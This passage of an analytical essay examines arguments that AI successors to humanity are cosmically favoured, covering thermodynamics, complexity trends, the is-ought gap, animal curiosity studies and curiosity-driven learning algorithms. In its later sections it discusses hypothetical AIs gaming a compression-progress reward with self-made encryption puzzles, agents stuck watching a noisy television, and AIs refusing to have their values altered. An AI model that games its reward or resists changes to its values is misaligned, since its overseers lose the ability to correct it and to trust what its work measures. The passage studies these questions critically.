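Q is the heat the process releases into its surroundings, and T is their temperature, in units that make Q/T a plain number. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to reverse. For example, when friction stops a billiard ball, the table warms slightly. For the ball to start rolling again by itself, the table's atoms would have to return that heat in one coordinated push.

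Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this result to compare two possible futures, II and III, for matter that starts in state I:

ln [P(I→II) / P(I→III)] ≈ Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

Each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III. Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as that outcome, so disordered outcomes have an advantage. R is the probability of the return journey. A higher R makes an outcome more likely because a low barrier between two states makes travel easier in both directions. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, divided by temperature. Φ is a correction for how much that heat varies from one route to another.

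If the first two terms are equal, the more likely outcome is the one whose formation released more heat and did so more reliably. A driven system can release more heat by absorbing more work from whatever drives it, as a child's swing absorbs more work when someone pushes it at the right rhythm. So matter under a regular push may tend to pass through arrangements that happen to be tuned to it. Perunov and colleagues stress that this would happen without any replication or natural selection.

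Verdon's version leaves out most of the equation. Perunov and colleagues state that maximising average heat release does not by itself make an outcome likely, because variation can cancel the advantage. Disorder and high barriers can also outweigh it. A structure that released a lot of heat in the past also may not keep doing so. In a 2015 paper, England gave the example of a goblet that absorbs vibrations until it shatters, leaving a pile of shards.

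Biophysicists haven't settled how much the theory explains. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial". One reason is that a path that absorbs work is more likely than its reversal, but may still be less likely than a different path from the same starting point. Other researchers keep building on the idea. *A Thermodynamic Model for the Emergence of Natural Selection* (2025) proposes that some chains of chemical reactions outlasted others before genes existed.

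The theory also needs an outside source of work. Sunlight provides one for the Earth, but the universe as a whole has no known source. A detailed critique, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, accepts England's derivation but argues that, for this reason, Verdon can't apply it to the universe as a whole. Even for planets, the theory predicts little without the details of their chemistry. Mercury is small but close to the Sun, so it absorbs and gives off roughly as much solar energy as the Earth does, yet it has no life. On Earth, sunlight ends up as heat whether it lands on a leaf or on bare soil.

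Readers of the critique objected that a tree may turn more light into heat than soil does, and that structure may help dissipate energy within some smaller system, if not in the universe as a whole. They may be right. Even so, dissipative adaptation could explain much about a particular pond without showing that the universe tends toward intelligence.

Verdon's argument looks weaker at the largest scale, because most of the entropy in the observable universe is in black holes. In the critique's example, a civilisation uses all the energy of the Milky Way and then stops two black holes from merging, to protect an inhabited system. Stopping the merger would prevent more entropy than the civilisation's energy use could produce in many times the present age of the universe. If the goal were to increase entropy, it would be better to throw the civilisation into a black hole.

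### Is there a trend?

Verdon could be wrong about the cause and still be right that complexity increases. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson tried to measure the increase in *Cosmic Evolution* (2001), using what he calls energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system each second divided by the system's mass. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has a mass of about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, which comes to 0.0002 watts per kilogram. Kilogram for kilogram, a person gives off about 10,000 times as much. Chaisson's approximate figures, converted to watts per kilogram, are:

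| System | Energy rate density |
|---|---|
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Earth's climate system | 0.0075 |
| Plants | 0.09 |
| Animals | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Modern society | 50 |

The order matches the order in which these things first appeared, and anyone can check the figures, unlike those of most theories of cosmic progress. But a one-kilogram electric kettle that draws 2,000 watts scores 40 times as high as modern society. A mouse uses several times as much energy per kilogram as a human. And if engineers halved the power a computer needed for the same work, its score would fall by half. Chaisson compares broad classes of system, so odd cases like the kettle don't refute the general pattern. But they do show that energy rate density doesn't always rise with the growth of mind, and it wouldn't if AI became more efficient.

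In 2023 the astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a new law of nature in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. They used a measure called functional information:

I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

F(E) is the fraction of all possible arrangements of a system that perform some function at level E or better. Suppose a combination lock has 10,000 settings and only one opens it. F is then 1/10,000, and the opening setting has about 13 bits of functional information. But if the function is holding down a stack of paper, every setting works, so F is 1 and the same setting has no functional information.

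So someone has to specify the function before the formula gives a number. Wong, Hazen and colleagues partly address this by describing three very general things that nature selects for: stable structures, processes that keep themselves going, and the generation of novelty. Persistence is a fairly neutral function, because a stable mineral outlasts an unstable one whether or not anyone prefers it, but a granite boulder also performs this function well. The law is also conditional. Functional information increases if many arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function, but the law doesn't guarantee that such selection will continue or that it will favour minds.

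The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought life's apparent progress could be explained without any push toward complexity. In *Full House* (1996) he imagined a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. Each step is as likely to go toward the wall as away from it, but the wall blocks one direction, so the drunk eventually falls into the gutter. The wall represents the least complexity life can have, and life began close to it. Random changes could then produce more complex organisms, but hardly any simpler ones.

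The mathematics supports him. Without a gutter, a walker who starts at the wall and takes n random steps ends up, on average, about 0.8√n steps away from it, or 8 steps after 100 and 80 after 10,000. The average distance keeps growing even though no step favours either direction, but the most likely place to find the walker is still close to the wall. Gould pointed out that the complexity of life follows a similar pattern. Bacteria have always been the most common form of life, while the most complex organisms form a long, thin tail.

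If Gould is right, lineages that start well above the minimum possible complexity should lose complexity about as often as they gain it. The biologist Daniel McShea compared the backbones of fossil and living mammals with those of their ancestors and found no general tendency towards greater complexity. Many parasites have become much simpler than their free-living ancestors. Other traits might behave differently, and natural selection has surely favoured complexity in some lineages. But a rise in maximum complexity is not, by itself, evidence of a drive towards complexity.

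McShea later argued that a different tendency is real. In *Biology's First Law* (2010), he and the philosopher Robert Brandon argued that diversity and complexity increase on average whenever there is variation and heredity, unless selection or some constraint prevents it. They compare this to a new picket fence, whose pickets start out identical. One gets chipped, another gets stained, and after some years no two are alike. Copies of a gene or segments of a body become different from one another in the same way.

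By complexity, McShea and Brandon mean only how much the parts differ from each other. The weathered fence is more complex in this sense, but it is a worse fence. So the tendency with perhaps the best claim to be a law is toward something successionists have no special reason to want. For the complexity they do want, such as brains and cultures, the record shows that the most complex examples have become more complex on one planet. That increase is remarkable, but it is a single case and may have taken a good deal of luck.

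### From "is" to "ought"

Suppose, though, that the evidence were much better, and that the whole universe tended toward more complex minds. The argument would then go like this:

1. The universe tends toward complexity.
2. Whatever the universe tends toward is good.
3. So complexity is good.

David Hume complained in 1740 that moralists move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Facts matter in moral arguments, but they support a moral conclusion only when combined with a value. For example, "This vaccine prevents measles" supports vaccinating children if we add that measles is bad for them. In the argument from the history of the universe, the second premise supplies the value, so the argument is valid, and the question is whether anyone believes that premise.

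If whatever the universe tends toward is good, then the heat death of the universe is good. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system almost never decreases. If the universe keeps expanding and cooling, it will eventually run out of free energy, and then stars can't shine and minds can't think. Cosmologists are unsure about the details, but the rise of entropy is far better supported than any law of increasing complexity. If heat death were good, we would have a reason to bring it closer by burning fuel for no purpose, but nobody wants that for its own sake.

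This is especially awkward for Verdon, because his theory says life is favoured because it turns free energy into entropy, a process that leads to heat death. But *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also calls life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" that people should maintain by finding energy beyond the solar system. This treats free energy as something to use for the sake of minds. That view is much more attractive, but its appeal comes from the value of minds, which the thermodynamics doesn't provide.

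A successionist could restrict the second premise to creative trends. That excludes heat death, but only because the successionist already prefers creation to destruction. People have always judged natural trends by their existing preferences. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before adulthood, and almost no one thought this pattern deserved respect once medicine could break it.

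Aristotle thought that a living thing's nature determines what is good for it, so an acorn that grows into an oak has done well and one that rots has failed. Perhaps a universe that produces minds has done well in the same way, but we don't have the same grounds for saying so. We can say that an acorn has failed because we know what acorns do when they flourish, and biologists can explain why they do it by pointing to the oaks they descend from. We know of only one universe, and we have no comparable account of what it would be for a universe to fail.

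The argument also gives no clear reason why anyone should help the trend toward greater intelligence. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* notes that people thrown from an aeroplane don't choose whether to obey gravity. If the trend is as strong as gravity, it needs no movement to accelerate it. If human choices can stop it, the outcome isn't settled, and people need some other reason to choose for or against it.

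### Cosmic purpose or human taste?

In a Vox article calling for a new humanism, Sigal Samuel accuses successionists of assuming, without saying so, that the cosmos has a purpose. The argument from cosmic history does need several assumptions that its defenders seldom state: that the universe has one overall direction, that the direction is toward intelligence, that a direction is a purpose, and that humans ought to serve that purpose. It also assumes that AI is the next step, when the next step could equally be wiser humans or something that evolves on another planet.

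Samuel charges successionists with believing in a cosmic purpose that doesn't exist. The other charge is that they smuggle in human taste, by giving a real human preference a grander name. The two charges are compatible, and human taste would explain why people looking for a cosmic purpose find it in brains and not in black holes.

The two charges apply to different people, though. Samuel's charge doesn't apply to someone who says "I want a universe full of minds, whatever the universe wants", because that person doesn't appeal to a cosmic purpose. The charge about taste describes them correctly, but they have already admitted it, so it is an objection only if there is something wrong with acting on a human value.

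Teilhard, by contrast, openly believed that God gave the universe its purpose. If he was right, the direction of the universe would not be a human invention, but we could still ask whether its purpose was good. If a creator had made the universe in order to fill it with paperclips, that wouldn't make paperclips worth having.

### The trend as a forecast

The best way to repair the argument is to drop the claim that the trend toward complexity makes anything good, and treat the trend as evidence about what will last. On this version, things that keep learning and gaining resources tend to outlast or absorb things that don't, so a plan to keep the world as it is will probably fail. People should therefore choose the best future that can survive, using a standard of "best" that doesn't come from the trend.

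This avoids Hume's objection, and it is the most sensible way to read Sutton's four premises. It is pointless to aim for a future that can't exist. A gardener who loves orchids but lives in a desert has reason to learn about cacti, even if cacti are no better than orchids.

How much the argument supports succession depends on its forecast, and the past gives mixed evidence. Bacteria have the best survival record of any living things, and they have lasted more than three billion years without growing more intelligent. Selection among future AIs might work quite differently from selection among microbes, but showing that would take facts about AIs and the people who build them. The history of stars has little bearing on it. Human decisions also affect the outcome. Sutton's first premise is that no one can coordinate the world, and a forecast that assumes this is a poor reason to stop trying.

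A future can also last without being good. A paperclip maximizer that defeated all its rivals would be extremely durable. Some defenders of effective accelerationism argue that the values that survive will be those that promote growth, so what ought to be and what is probable will converge. But that is only a prediction about which values people or machines will hold later. If a cruel empire conquered the world and taught every child to admire it, admiration for the empire would be the value that survived, but the conquest would still have been wrong.

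Successionists who accept the repair can no longer claim that the history of the universe supports their view. They can still say that some kind of succession is likely, and that they would prefer a successor that carries on curiosity and growth to one that makes paperclips, but most of their critics share that preference.

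## Would any capable mind care about novelty?

If every capable mind came to love novelty on its own, successionists could worry much less about which successor humanity gets. But according to step 3 of the charge, most possible minds wouldn't love novelty. Novelty is a hard case for that claim because it is obviously useful. A mind that never tries anything new can't learn much, so it won't be very capable.

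### The human kind of boredom

Yudkowsky gave his main argument about novelty in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness as the human qualities whose loss would do the most damage to the future, but he means a specific kind of boredom. People don't get bored with breathing or learning from evidence, even after decades of doing each in the same way. But they do get bored with playing one level of a video game for ever, even if the colour of a few pixels changes.

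So he thinks people want "a steady trickle of mid-level novelty". The middle level lies between simple processes that support everything else, such as breathing, and very general ones with room for endless variety, such as thinking. He counts something as new if it contains something to learn that earlier insights didn't cover.

He imagines a conscious chess computer to show how much novelty depends on the level at which a mind looks. Each game seems new to the computer as long as it sees only the board. If it could watch its own program run, it would see the same routine evaluating positions in every game, and it might never enjoy chess again.

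Yudkowsky accepts that the wish for novelty began as a means to other things. Exploring helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so evolution gave them a liking for it, just as it gave them a liking for sex that persists when people use contraception. Humans now value exploring for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer would explore only as long as doing so led to more paperclips, then keep using the best method it had found.

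He allows that evolved aliens might share this sort of boredom, though they might not. Without it, they might spend their whole history playing the most exciting level of the most exciting game they had ever found. Aliens who got bored much faster than we do might never play any game long enough to become good at it.

### Tyler's reply

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's posts, replied that boredom is a universal instrumental value. Agents that keep repeating themselves miss better ways of reaching their goals, so a wide class of agents will avoid repetition even if nobody builds boredom into them. A gold-mining machine would get bored with research that never made its digging more profitable, though not with the digging itself. Tyler thought Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer stopped exploring only because it had run out of useful things to find. An efficient agent with most of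 its space still unexplored would act bored whenever it started repeating itself.

Yudkowsky answered in 2011 that efficient agents would converge on one way of balancing exploration against exploitation (using the best option found so far). But he thought that balance would produce a future humans would find worthless. He gave the same example as in *Value is Fragile*, a mind that lacks only boredom and repeats one experience for ever.

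Tyler complained that this was asserted with little argument. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, he objected that it made little sense to expect such agents to explore and then settle into tedious repetition. He argued that nearly any ambitious agent would have a reason to expand through the galaxy, and that learning how would take a very long time because the experiments would be so large. Another reader suspected him of confusing the feeling of boredom with bored behaviour. Tyler said the distinction was irrelevant because the dispute was about whether the future would be dull. He was right if "dull" describes what happens in that future. But someone who thinks the future's value would come from the successor's experiences also has to ask whether the successor has any.

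### When to stop looking

Tyler and Yudkowsky agree that an efficient agent would explore. They disagree about how much, and a simple calculation helps.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options each round and wants the largest total payoff. It knows that the first pays 0.6 every round. The second, which it hasn't tried, pays a fixed amount that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and one trial will reveal it.

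The untried option yields 0.5 on average, so the agent loses 0.1 on average in the round when it tries it. But there is a 40% chance that the option yields more than 0.6, and when it does, it is better by 0.2 on average. Trying it therefore gains 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 on average in every later round. With two rounds left, the agent would give up 0.1 to gain 0.08, so it shouldn't try the new option. With three rounds left, it would gain 0.16, so it should. After the trial, it has nothing more to learn, and it repeats the better option until the end.

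Now suppose the supply of untried options never runs out. If the best option so far pays m, and n rounds remain including the present one, another trial is worth making when

(n − 1)(1 − m)² / 2 > m − 1/2

The left side is the average gain over all the later rounds, and the right side is the average loss from the trial. The two are equal when m = √n / (1 + √n). Once the agent has an option that is worth more than this, it stops searching. It never starts again, because each passing round leaves less time to benefit from a discovery.

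| Rounds available | Search stops when the best option pays about | Average number of trials (roughly) | Share of rounds spent on trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

Tyler is right that an agent with a long future would explore a lot. The number of trials grows without limit as the future gets longer. But the share of its time the agent spends on trials shrinks towards zero, as Yudkowsky expected, and it spends the rest on repetition.

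Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI controls a billion galaxies and wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It might use up one galaxy over a million years, never trying the same recipe twice, and then turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. It would know that a human would find its life boring, but it would have no reason to care.

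But their picture depends on payoffs having a ceiling. Once a cheesecake is nearly perfect, further research can't improve it much. Suppose instead that a few options are enormously better than the rest, so that one in a hundred has a payoff above 10, one in ten thousand has a payoff above 100, and the chance of a payoff above x is 1/x² (for x of at least 1). An agent with a million rounds would then spend about 40% of them exploring, on average, and giving it more rounds wouldn't reduce that share.

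There is probably a limit to how efficiently paperclips can be made, because each one must take some minimum amount of matter and energy. The search for deep mathematical theorems may have no such limit. So an efficient agent will settle into endless repetition after a short search only if its goal has a nearly perfect method that isn't too hard to find. Still, even the agent that explores 40% of the time does so for the gains, and it stops when they no longer justify the effort.

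### A world that keeps changing

The calculation also assumed that each option always gives the same reward. Suppose instead that every option's reward changes at random after every 1,000 rounds, and the agent knows this. Each stretch of 1,000 rounds is then a new problem, so the agent starts searching again after every change. It makes roughly 30 trials in each stretch before it settles on an option with a reward of about 0.97 or more. Over a million rounds, it makes about 30,000 trials, compared with 1,000 in a stable world.

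Faster change increases the share of time spent searching, but only up to a point. If the payoffs changed every round, a trial would give no information about the next round, so there would be no reason to explore. Continued exploration is worthwhile only if knowledge stays useful for a while and then goes out of date.

This helps Tyler, but an agent can keep checking for changes without seeking novelty. A night watchman tries the same doors every night because one might have been unlocked since his last round, but he would prefer that nothing new ever happened.

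Rivals who adapt are a better source of novelty, because they learn to defeat whatever an agent does repeatedly. In some contests, such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, which makes the moves unpredictable but doesn't involve any new ideas. In richer contests, such as chess or war, a player can gain by inventing a strategy that opponents haven't learned to counter, which gives them a reason to invent something in return.

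One critic of *Value is Fragile* thought Yudkowsky had left this out because he was imagining an AI so far ahead that it had no competitors. The critic argued that only minds able to keep learning would remain powerful if intelligent rivals kept changing the environment. Whether competition among AIs would last, and what values it would favour, is a separate question. But even constant competition would guarantee only that powerful minds kept learning. They might not value novelty for its own sake, just as a general who invents new tactics to win a war may be very happy to stop when it is over.

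### Curiosity without enjoyment

Minds in the real world can't do calculations like these for every fact they might look into. For example, nobody can work out in advance the value of knowing why one patch of ground is a slightly different colour. A curious person looks anyway, without doing the calculation, and occasionally finds buried treasure. One could argue that any mind with limited computing power needs something like curiosity.

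Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a capable mind would need to investigate new things, but wouldn't need to enjoy it. It could notice that apparently useless facts sometimes turn out to matter, and adopt a policy of investigating oddities when doing so takes little effort. It could improve the policy as it learned which oddities were worth investigating. They compare adding delight to such a policy with taking a pill that makes people love opening car doors. People open car doors to go somewhere, and someone who loved opening them might never drive away.

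That is a good reason to doubt that a mind without curiosity would choose to add it. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, less convincingly, that an AI that began with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. On the same page, they describe an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and turns down the chance to become happy because it would make fewer cubes if it were happy. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would refuse to have that value removed, because there would then be less discovery.

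They partly allow for this. They separate having a drive from endorsing it, and expect the drive to be replaced only if the AI doesn't prefer to keep it. They also concede that language models might come to want some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. So a mind's starting point matters a great deal, because a mind that already loves novelty, and approves of doing so, has a reason to keep that love, while a mind without it has no reason to acquire it.

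### Curious animals

Animals give us some evidence of how minds start out when nobody designs them. Many explore roughly as they should according to the calculation. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness: Temporality* describes how forager bees first fly from the hive in random directions to learn about the area, and later switch to long, direct flights to food. Lemurs, monkeys and apes look for information about where food is hidden, according to *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* (2025). But the information leads to food, so these animals could be seeking it only as a means to food.

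A better test offers animals information they can't use. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which an animal chooses between two options. Either choice leads to a short wait, often about ten seconds, and then to food or to nothing. After one choice, a signal immediately shows which it will be, while after the other the animal has to wait to find out. The signal doesn't help the animal get more food, yet monkeys, rats, mice, pigeons and starlings all prefer the option with the signal. Pigeons and starlings prefer it even when it yields only a fifth as much food. Rats stop choosing it when they would lose too much food, and goldfish showed no preference although they had learned how the task worked. At the time of the review, nobody had published such a test on an invertebrate.

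These animals may not be curious in the human sense. They may just like a signal that means food is coming, and pigeons seem to lose interest when the signals announce only bad news. Alternatively, the preference may be useful in the wild, where an animal that learns there is no food can look elsewhere, but not in the laboratory, where it can't leave. Ajuwon and colleagues think the most convincing evidence of human-like curiosity comes mainly from one species, the rhesus macaque. In macaques, dopamine neurons that respond to the value of food and water also respond to the value of information, and the monkeys want information more when they are more uncertain.

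Yudkowsky explains the human love of novelty much like a misfiring habit, as a strategy that evolved because it was useful and that continues when it isn't. People can tell us that they value discovery and would be sorry to lose the wish for it, but starlings can't, so the experiments don't show whether the birds want to know or just have a habit of choosing the signal.

Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, tried to rule out food as a motive. They trained 17 kea, New Zealand parrots known for their curiosity, to push a tool into a box to release a peanut. In some trials they secretly disconnected the mechanism and delivered the peanut by hand. The birds got the same reward either way and then had thirty seconds to look inside the box.

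Fifteen of the 17 kea looked in at least once. A smaller proportion of three-year-old children looked in a version of the same task, but they were more likely to look when the mechanism had failed, while the failure made no difference to the kea. So the kea were interested in the box, but the experiment didn't show that they wanted an explanation. An earlier study compared chimpanzees with five-year-olds, using blocks that looked normal but wouldn't stand up. Only the children inspected these blocks more than ordinary ones. But as Smith and colleagues point out, the faulty blocks also earned no food, which makes the result hard to interpret.

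Octopuses would be the most informative case, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago and their brains evolved independently. *Evidence of play behavior in captive California two-spot octopuses* (Jarmoluk and Pelled, 2025) describes nine captive octopuses, three of which learned to unscrew the cap of a test tube to get a shrimp. After eating, all three played with the cap. They let it float up into the current, caught it, pulled it in and released it again, more than five times in a row. One octopus did this on five occasions, another on two and the third on one.

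Play of this kind has no obvious immediate use. Biologists often explain play in young mammals as practice for adult life, especially social life, but *The Case for Octopus Consciousness: Valence* notes that octopuses are not social animals. Even so, the evidence comes from only three octopuses in one laboratory, and this wasn't a controlled experiment. Repeatedly catching the same cap also isn't clearly novelty-seeking.

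### One origin or several?

The number of times curiosity evolved matters more here than the number of species that have it. The ancestors of birds and mammals separated about 319 million years ago. If both groups inherited a taste for useless information from a common ancestor, monkeys, pigeons and people count as one case, and may share the taste only because they are related. If birds and mammals developed it separately, there are at least two cases, and the taste starts to resemble the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved independently.

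The goldfish result doesn't settle whether the taste appeared once, after the ancestors of birds and mammals had separated from those of goldfish, or twice. Tests on lizards and turtles would help, because they also descend from the common ancestor of birds and mammals. If they lacked the taste, separate origins would be more likely. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest testing cuttlefish, relatives of the octopus. If cuttlefish also gave up food for information they couldn't use, that would be good evidence that such a preference has evolved more than once.

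Even if curiosity had evolved repeatedly, that would still be evidence about animals. They all have limited brains and short lives, and natural selection shaped them without planning ahead. Evolution couldn't give a monkey a theory of which facts would be useful in ten years, but it could make finding things out feel good. Some artificial minds will have similar limits, so repeated evolution would make curiosity in machines more plausible, but it wouldn't show that a mind able to plan its own research needs the same feeling.

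### Do all humans want novelty?

In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the boredom Yudkowsky described was common to humans or only his own. Plenty of people, Hanson wrote, are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as the money and status keep coming. They may want a new car every year or a promotion every two years, but he thought they wanted these things as signs of status and didn't expect to learn anything from them.

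Yudkowsky asked in reply whether such people watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. He thought their lives looked repetitive to Hanson only because Hanson was viewing them from a distance. Other readers divided video game players into those who can enjoy the same racing game thousands of times and those who need new adventures. One reader suggested that devoted racers notice small differences that other people miss. Another objected that if watching the same film again can count as novelty, the word has lost its usual meaning.

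The objection is a good one. Yudkowsky's definition of novelty requires something to learn, so people who still enjoy their weekly bowling long after they have stopped improving are a problem for him, as are people who find comfort in saying the same prayer every day. They may enjoy the company, or the prayer's meaning, more than any novelty. A defender could always find some small difference between two experiences, but it wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's definition unless there was something to learn from it.

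Nobody in the exchange offered data, so we can't tell from it how common each temperament is. But it does show that a wish for endless discovery isn't obviously universal among humans. Most people probably want some novelty and a good deal of repetition, in proportions that vary between people and perhaps with age.

If Hanson is right, a successor devoted to endless discovery would share the values of only some humans, so the phrase "human values" in step 4 is too broad. That would make successionists look even more parochial than their critics claimed. But it would also weaken Yudkowsky's claim that a future without novelty would be nearly worthless by human standards, because people who are content to repeat what they love would lose less in such a future than he would.

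### Novelty as a means and as an end

Minds unlike those of humans would also seek novelty as a means to other goals. An agent has a reason to try new things if it doesn't yet know the best way to get what it wants and has enough time to use what it finds. This applies to a paperclip maximizer as well as to a person. Successionists can therefore expect almost any capable successor to do some science. But they can't expect the science to continue forever, because that depends on the successor's goal, how fast the world changes and whether the successor has rivals.

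Step 3 is only partly right about novelty as an end. The arguments about efficient agents show that a mind could be extremely capable without caring about novelty for its own sake, but not that *most* possible minds would be like this. "Most" has no clear meaning here until someone says how to count possible minds, and nobody will choose an AI at random from all of them. The animal evidence also makes it doubtful that only humans have this value. If macaques want information for its own sake, then either the value extends beyond humans or "minds like theirs" includes monkeys. If octopuses turned out to want it too, it would be odd to keep calling it a human value.

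Step 3 would be easier to defend if it were the weaker claim that a capable mind can lack a love of novelty, so nobody should assume a successor will have one. That would still give successionists a reason to check whether it does. It would be hard to tell by watching the successor at work, because an AI that loves discovery and one that merely uses it will behave alike as long as discovery is useful. Experimenters could instead test whether the AI will give up something it wants for an answer it can't use, as they did with starlings.

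## What happens when machines are built to seek novelty?

Researchers have been building machines that seek novelty since 1990, which required defining novelty precisely enough for a program to pursue it. Their results are therefore relevant to step 2 of the charge, that no neutral measure picks out what successionists mean. They are also relevant to step 3, because some recent machines behave as if they were curious when nobody has given them a task.

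### Interest as progress in compression

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes that data is interesting to an observer for as long as the observer is getting better at compressing it. His curious agent keeps a record of everything it has observed. A compressor, which could be a neural network, searches the record for patterns that let it describe the same data in fewer bits. When it finds one, the agent gets a reward equal to the number of bits saved, and a learning program comes to favour actions that bring such rewards. The reward at step t + 1 is

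r(t + 1) = C(pₜ, h) − C(pₜ₊₁, h)

Here h is the whole record up to that step, pₜ and pₜ₊₁ are the compressor before and after its latest learning, and C(p, h) is the number of bits p needs to describe h. Both versions describe the same record, so the agent gets no reward just because new data has arrived.

Suppose the agent reads the four strings used earlier to compare measures of complexity. The coin flips take about a million bits to describe however long the agent studies them, so it earns nothing from them. It learns the pattern in the zeros almost at once, and then earns nothing more from them. Pi looks like noise until the agent works out the rule, which earns it nearly a million bits at once. The agent earns bits from the library gradually, as it learns spelling, then grammar, then how stories tend to end. The total is probably smaller than for pi, because much of the text can't be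 compressed, but the library stays interesting for much longer.

The definition therefore excludes both noise and what the observer already knows. An agent in a dark room soon predicts everything it sees, and one watching white noise never learns to predict it. Both get bored because their predictions are not improving.

Nothing in Schmidhuber's formula is specific to humans, and he applies it to babies, comedians, mathematicians and machines. He argues that any intelligent system with goals should want to compress the record of its past, because patterns in the past help it to plan. He recommends building this drive into machines, since one with limited computing power might take far too long to discover that curiosity is useful. But this argument supports curiosity only as a means to other goals, so even a paperclip maximizer could accept it.

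The formula's result also depends on the learner. Schmidhuber notes that a simple statistical program would never find the pattern in the digits of pi, so they would be as boring to it as coin flips. He thinks that Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop because its structure is harder for most listeners to learn, and that people who have studied it tend to like it more.

Yudkowsky raised a more serious problem when Schmidhuber proposed compression progress as a goal for AI at a conference in 2009. He suggested that an AI with this goal would build devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the keys. An encrypted string of a million bits looks like noise and takes a million bits to describe until the key is revealed, after which it takes a few hundred. The AI could repeat this forever with new keys and would get far more reward than by waiting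 for the discovery of another law of physics.

So interest can be defined without mentioning humans, but maximizing it leads to an absurd result, as maximizing the measures of complexity did. A mind that pursued only compression progress would fill the universe with locked boxes and keys.

### The noisy television

Schmidhuber's first version had a simpler flaw. In 1990 he rewarded a program for its prediction errors, assuming that it would learn from them. A year later he pointed out that such a program could get stuck on noise, which it would always fail to predict, and he began rewarding improvement in its predictions instead. But errors are easier to measure than improvement, and many researchers went on rewarding errors.

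Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with prediction error as the only reward. One version scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games without being rewarded for its score. In Breakout, a game about knocking out bricks with a ball, the agent learned to stay alive because dying reset the wall to a pattern it could already predict. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other kept up such long rallies that they broke the game's software.

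Burda and colleagues attribute these results to game designers, who arrange their games so that players who explore make progress. In some games, exploring didn't help, and the curious agents did worse than random play. So although the agents had learned nothing from human text, their results may not be evidence that novelty leads any mind to things humans enjoy.

Burda and colleagues then built a test that researchers had mostly discussed as a thought experiment. An agent had to find a goal in a maze of nine rooms. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while those also rewarded for curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel at any time. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal.

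Later methods reduced the problem without removing it. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) describes a maze in which the agent carries the television around and can watch it at any moment. An agent using a new method with a memory of past surprises did slightly better than an agent with no curiosity, but it still got its highest curiosity rewards from watching television.

Rewarding progress avoids this trap in principle, but a machine can measure its progress only after it has learned something. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) looked for a way to predict progress. They proved that the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and they found the same pattern in experiments on three simple kinds of computing system. A machine could use this result to decide when to give up on something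 without consulting a human, but the result doesn't predict whether the next breakthrough would be a law of physics or another of Yudkowsky's keys.

### Searching for novelty alone

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's method, novelty search, has no goal. It evolves a population of programs and keeps the ones whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier programs. In a 2011 experiment, they evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze full of dead ends. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, evolution solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, because the robots kept ending up in dead ends near the exit. When they selected for novelty and ignored the exit, it solved the maze in 39 of 40.

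Stanley and Lehman concluded that the steps toward a great discovery often don't resemble it, so someone who accepts only visible progress toward the goal will miss them. That is a good argument for novelty as a means, but novelty search also needs a rule for what counts as different. In the maze, two robots counted as different if they finished in different places. If the rule had compared every wobble in their paths, evolution could have produced new wobbles forever without any robot leaving the first corridor. Lehman and Stanley chose a rule that suited a maze, but a mind exploring the whole universe would need one that covered everything it might find.

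### Borrowing human judgement

In a later project with Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune, Lehman and Stanley stopped looking for such a rule. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues that every formula for interestingness fails when a machine optimises it. An agent rewarded for learning could spend forever rearranging cutlery into slightly different patterns, since each is new and learnable. People find this dull, and they write constantly about what they find dull or interesting, so Zhang and colleagues asked a language model trained on human writing to judge what is interesting.

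Their system first measures how fast the agent's success rate on each task is changing, which favours tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard. It then gives a language model a list of what the agent can already do and has it label other tasks as interesting or boring. If the model labels a task boring, the system makes the agent a thousand times less likely to practise it.

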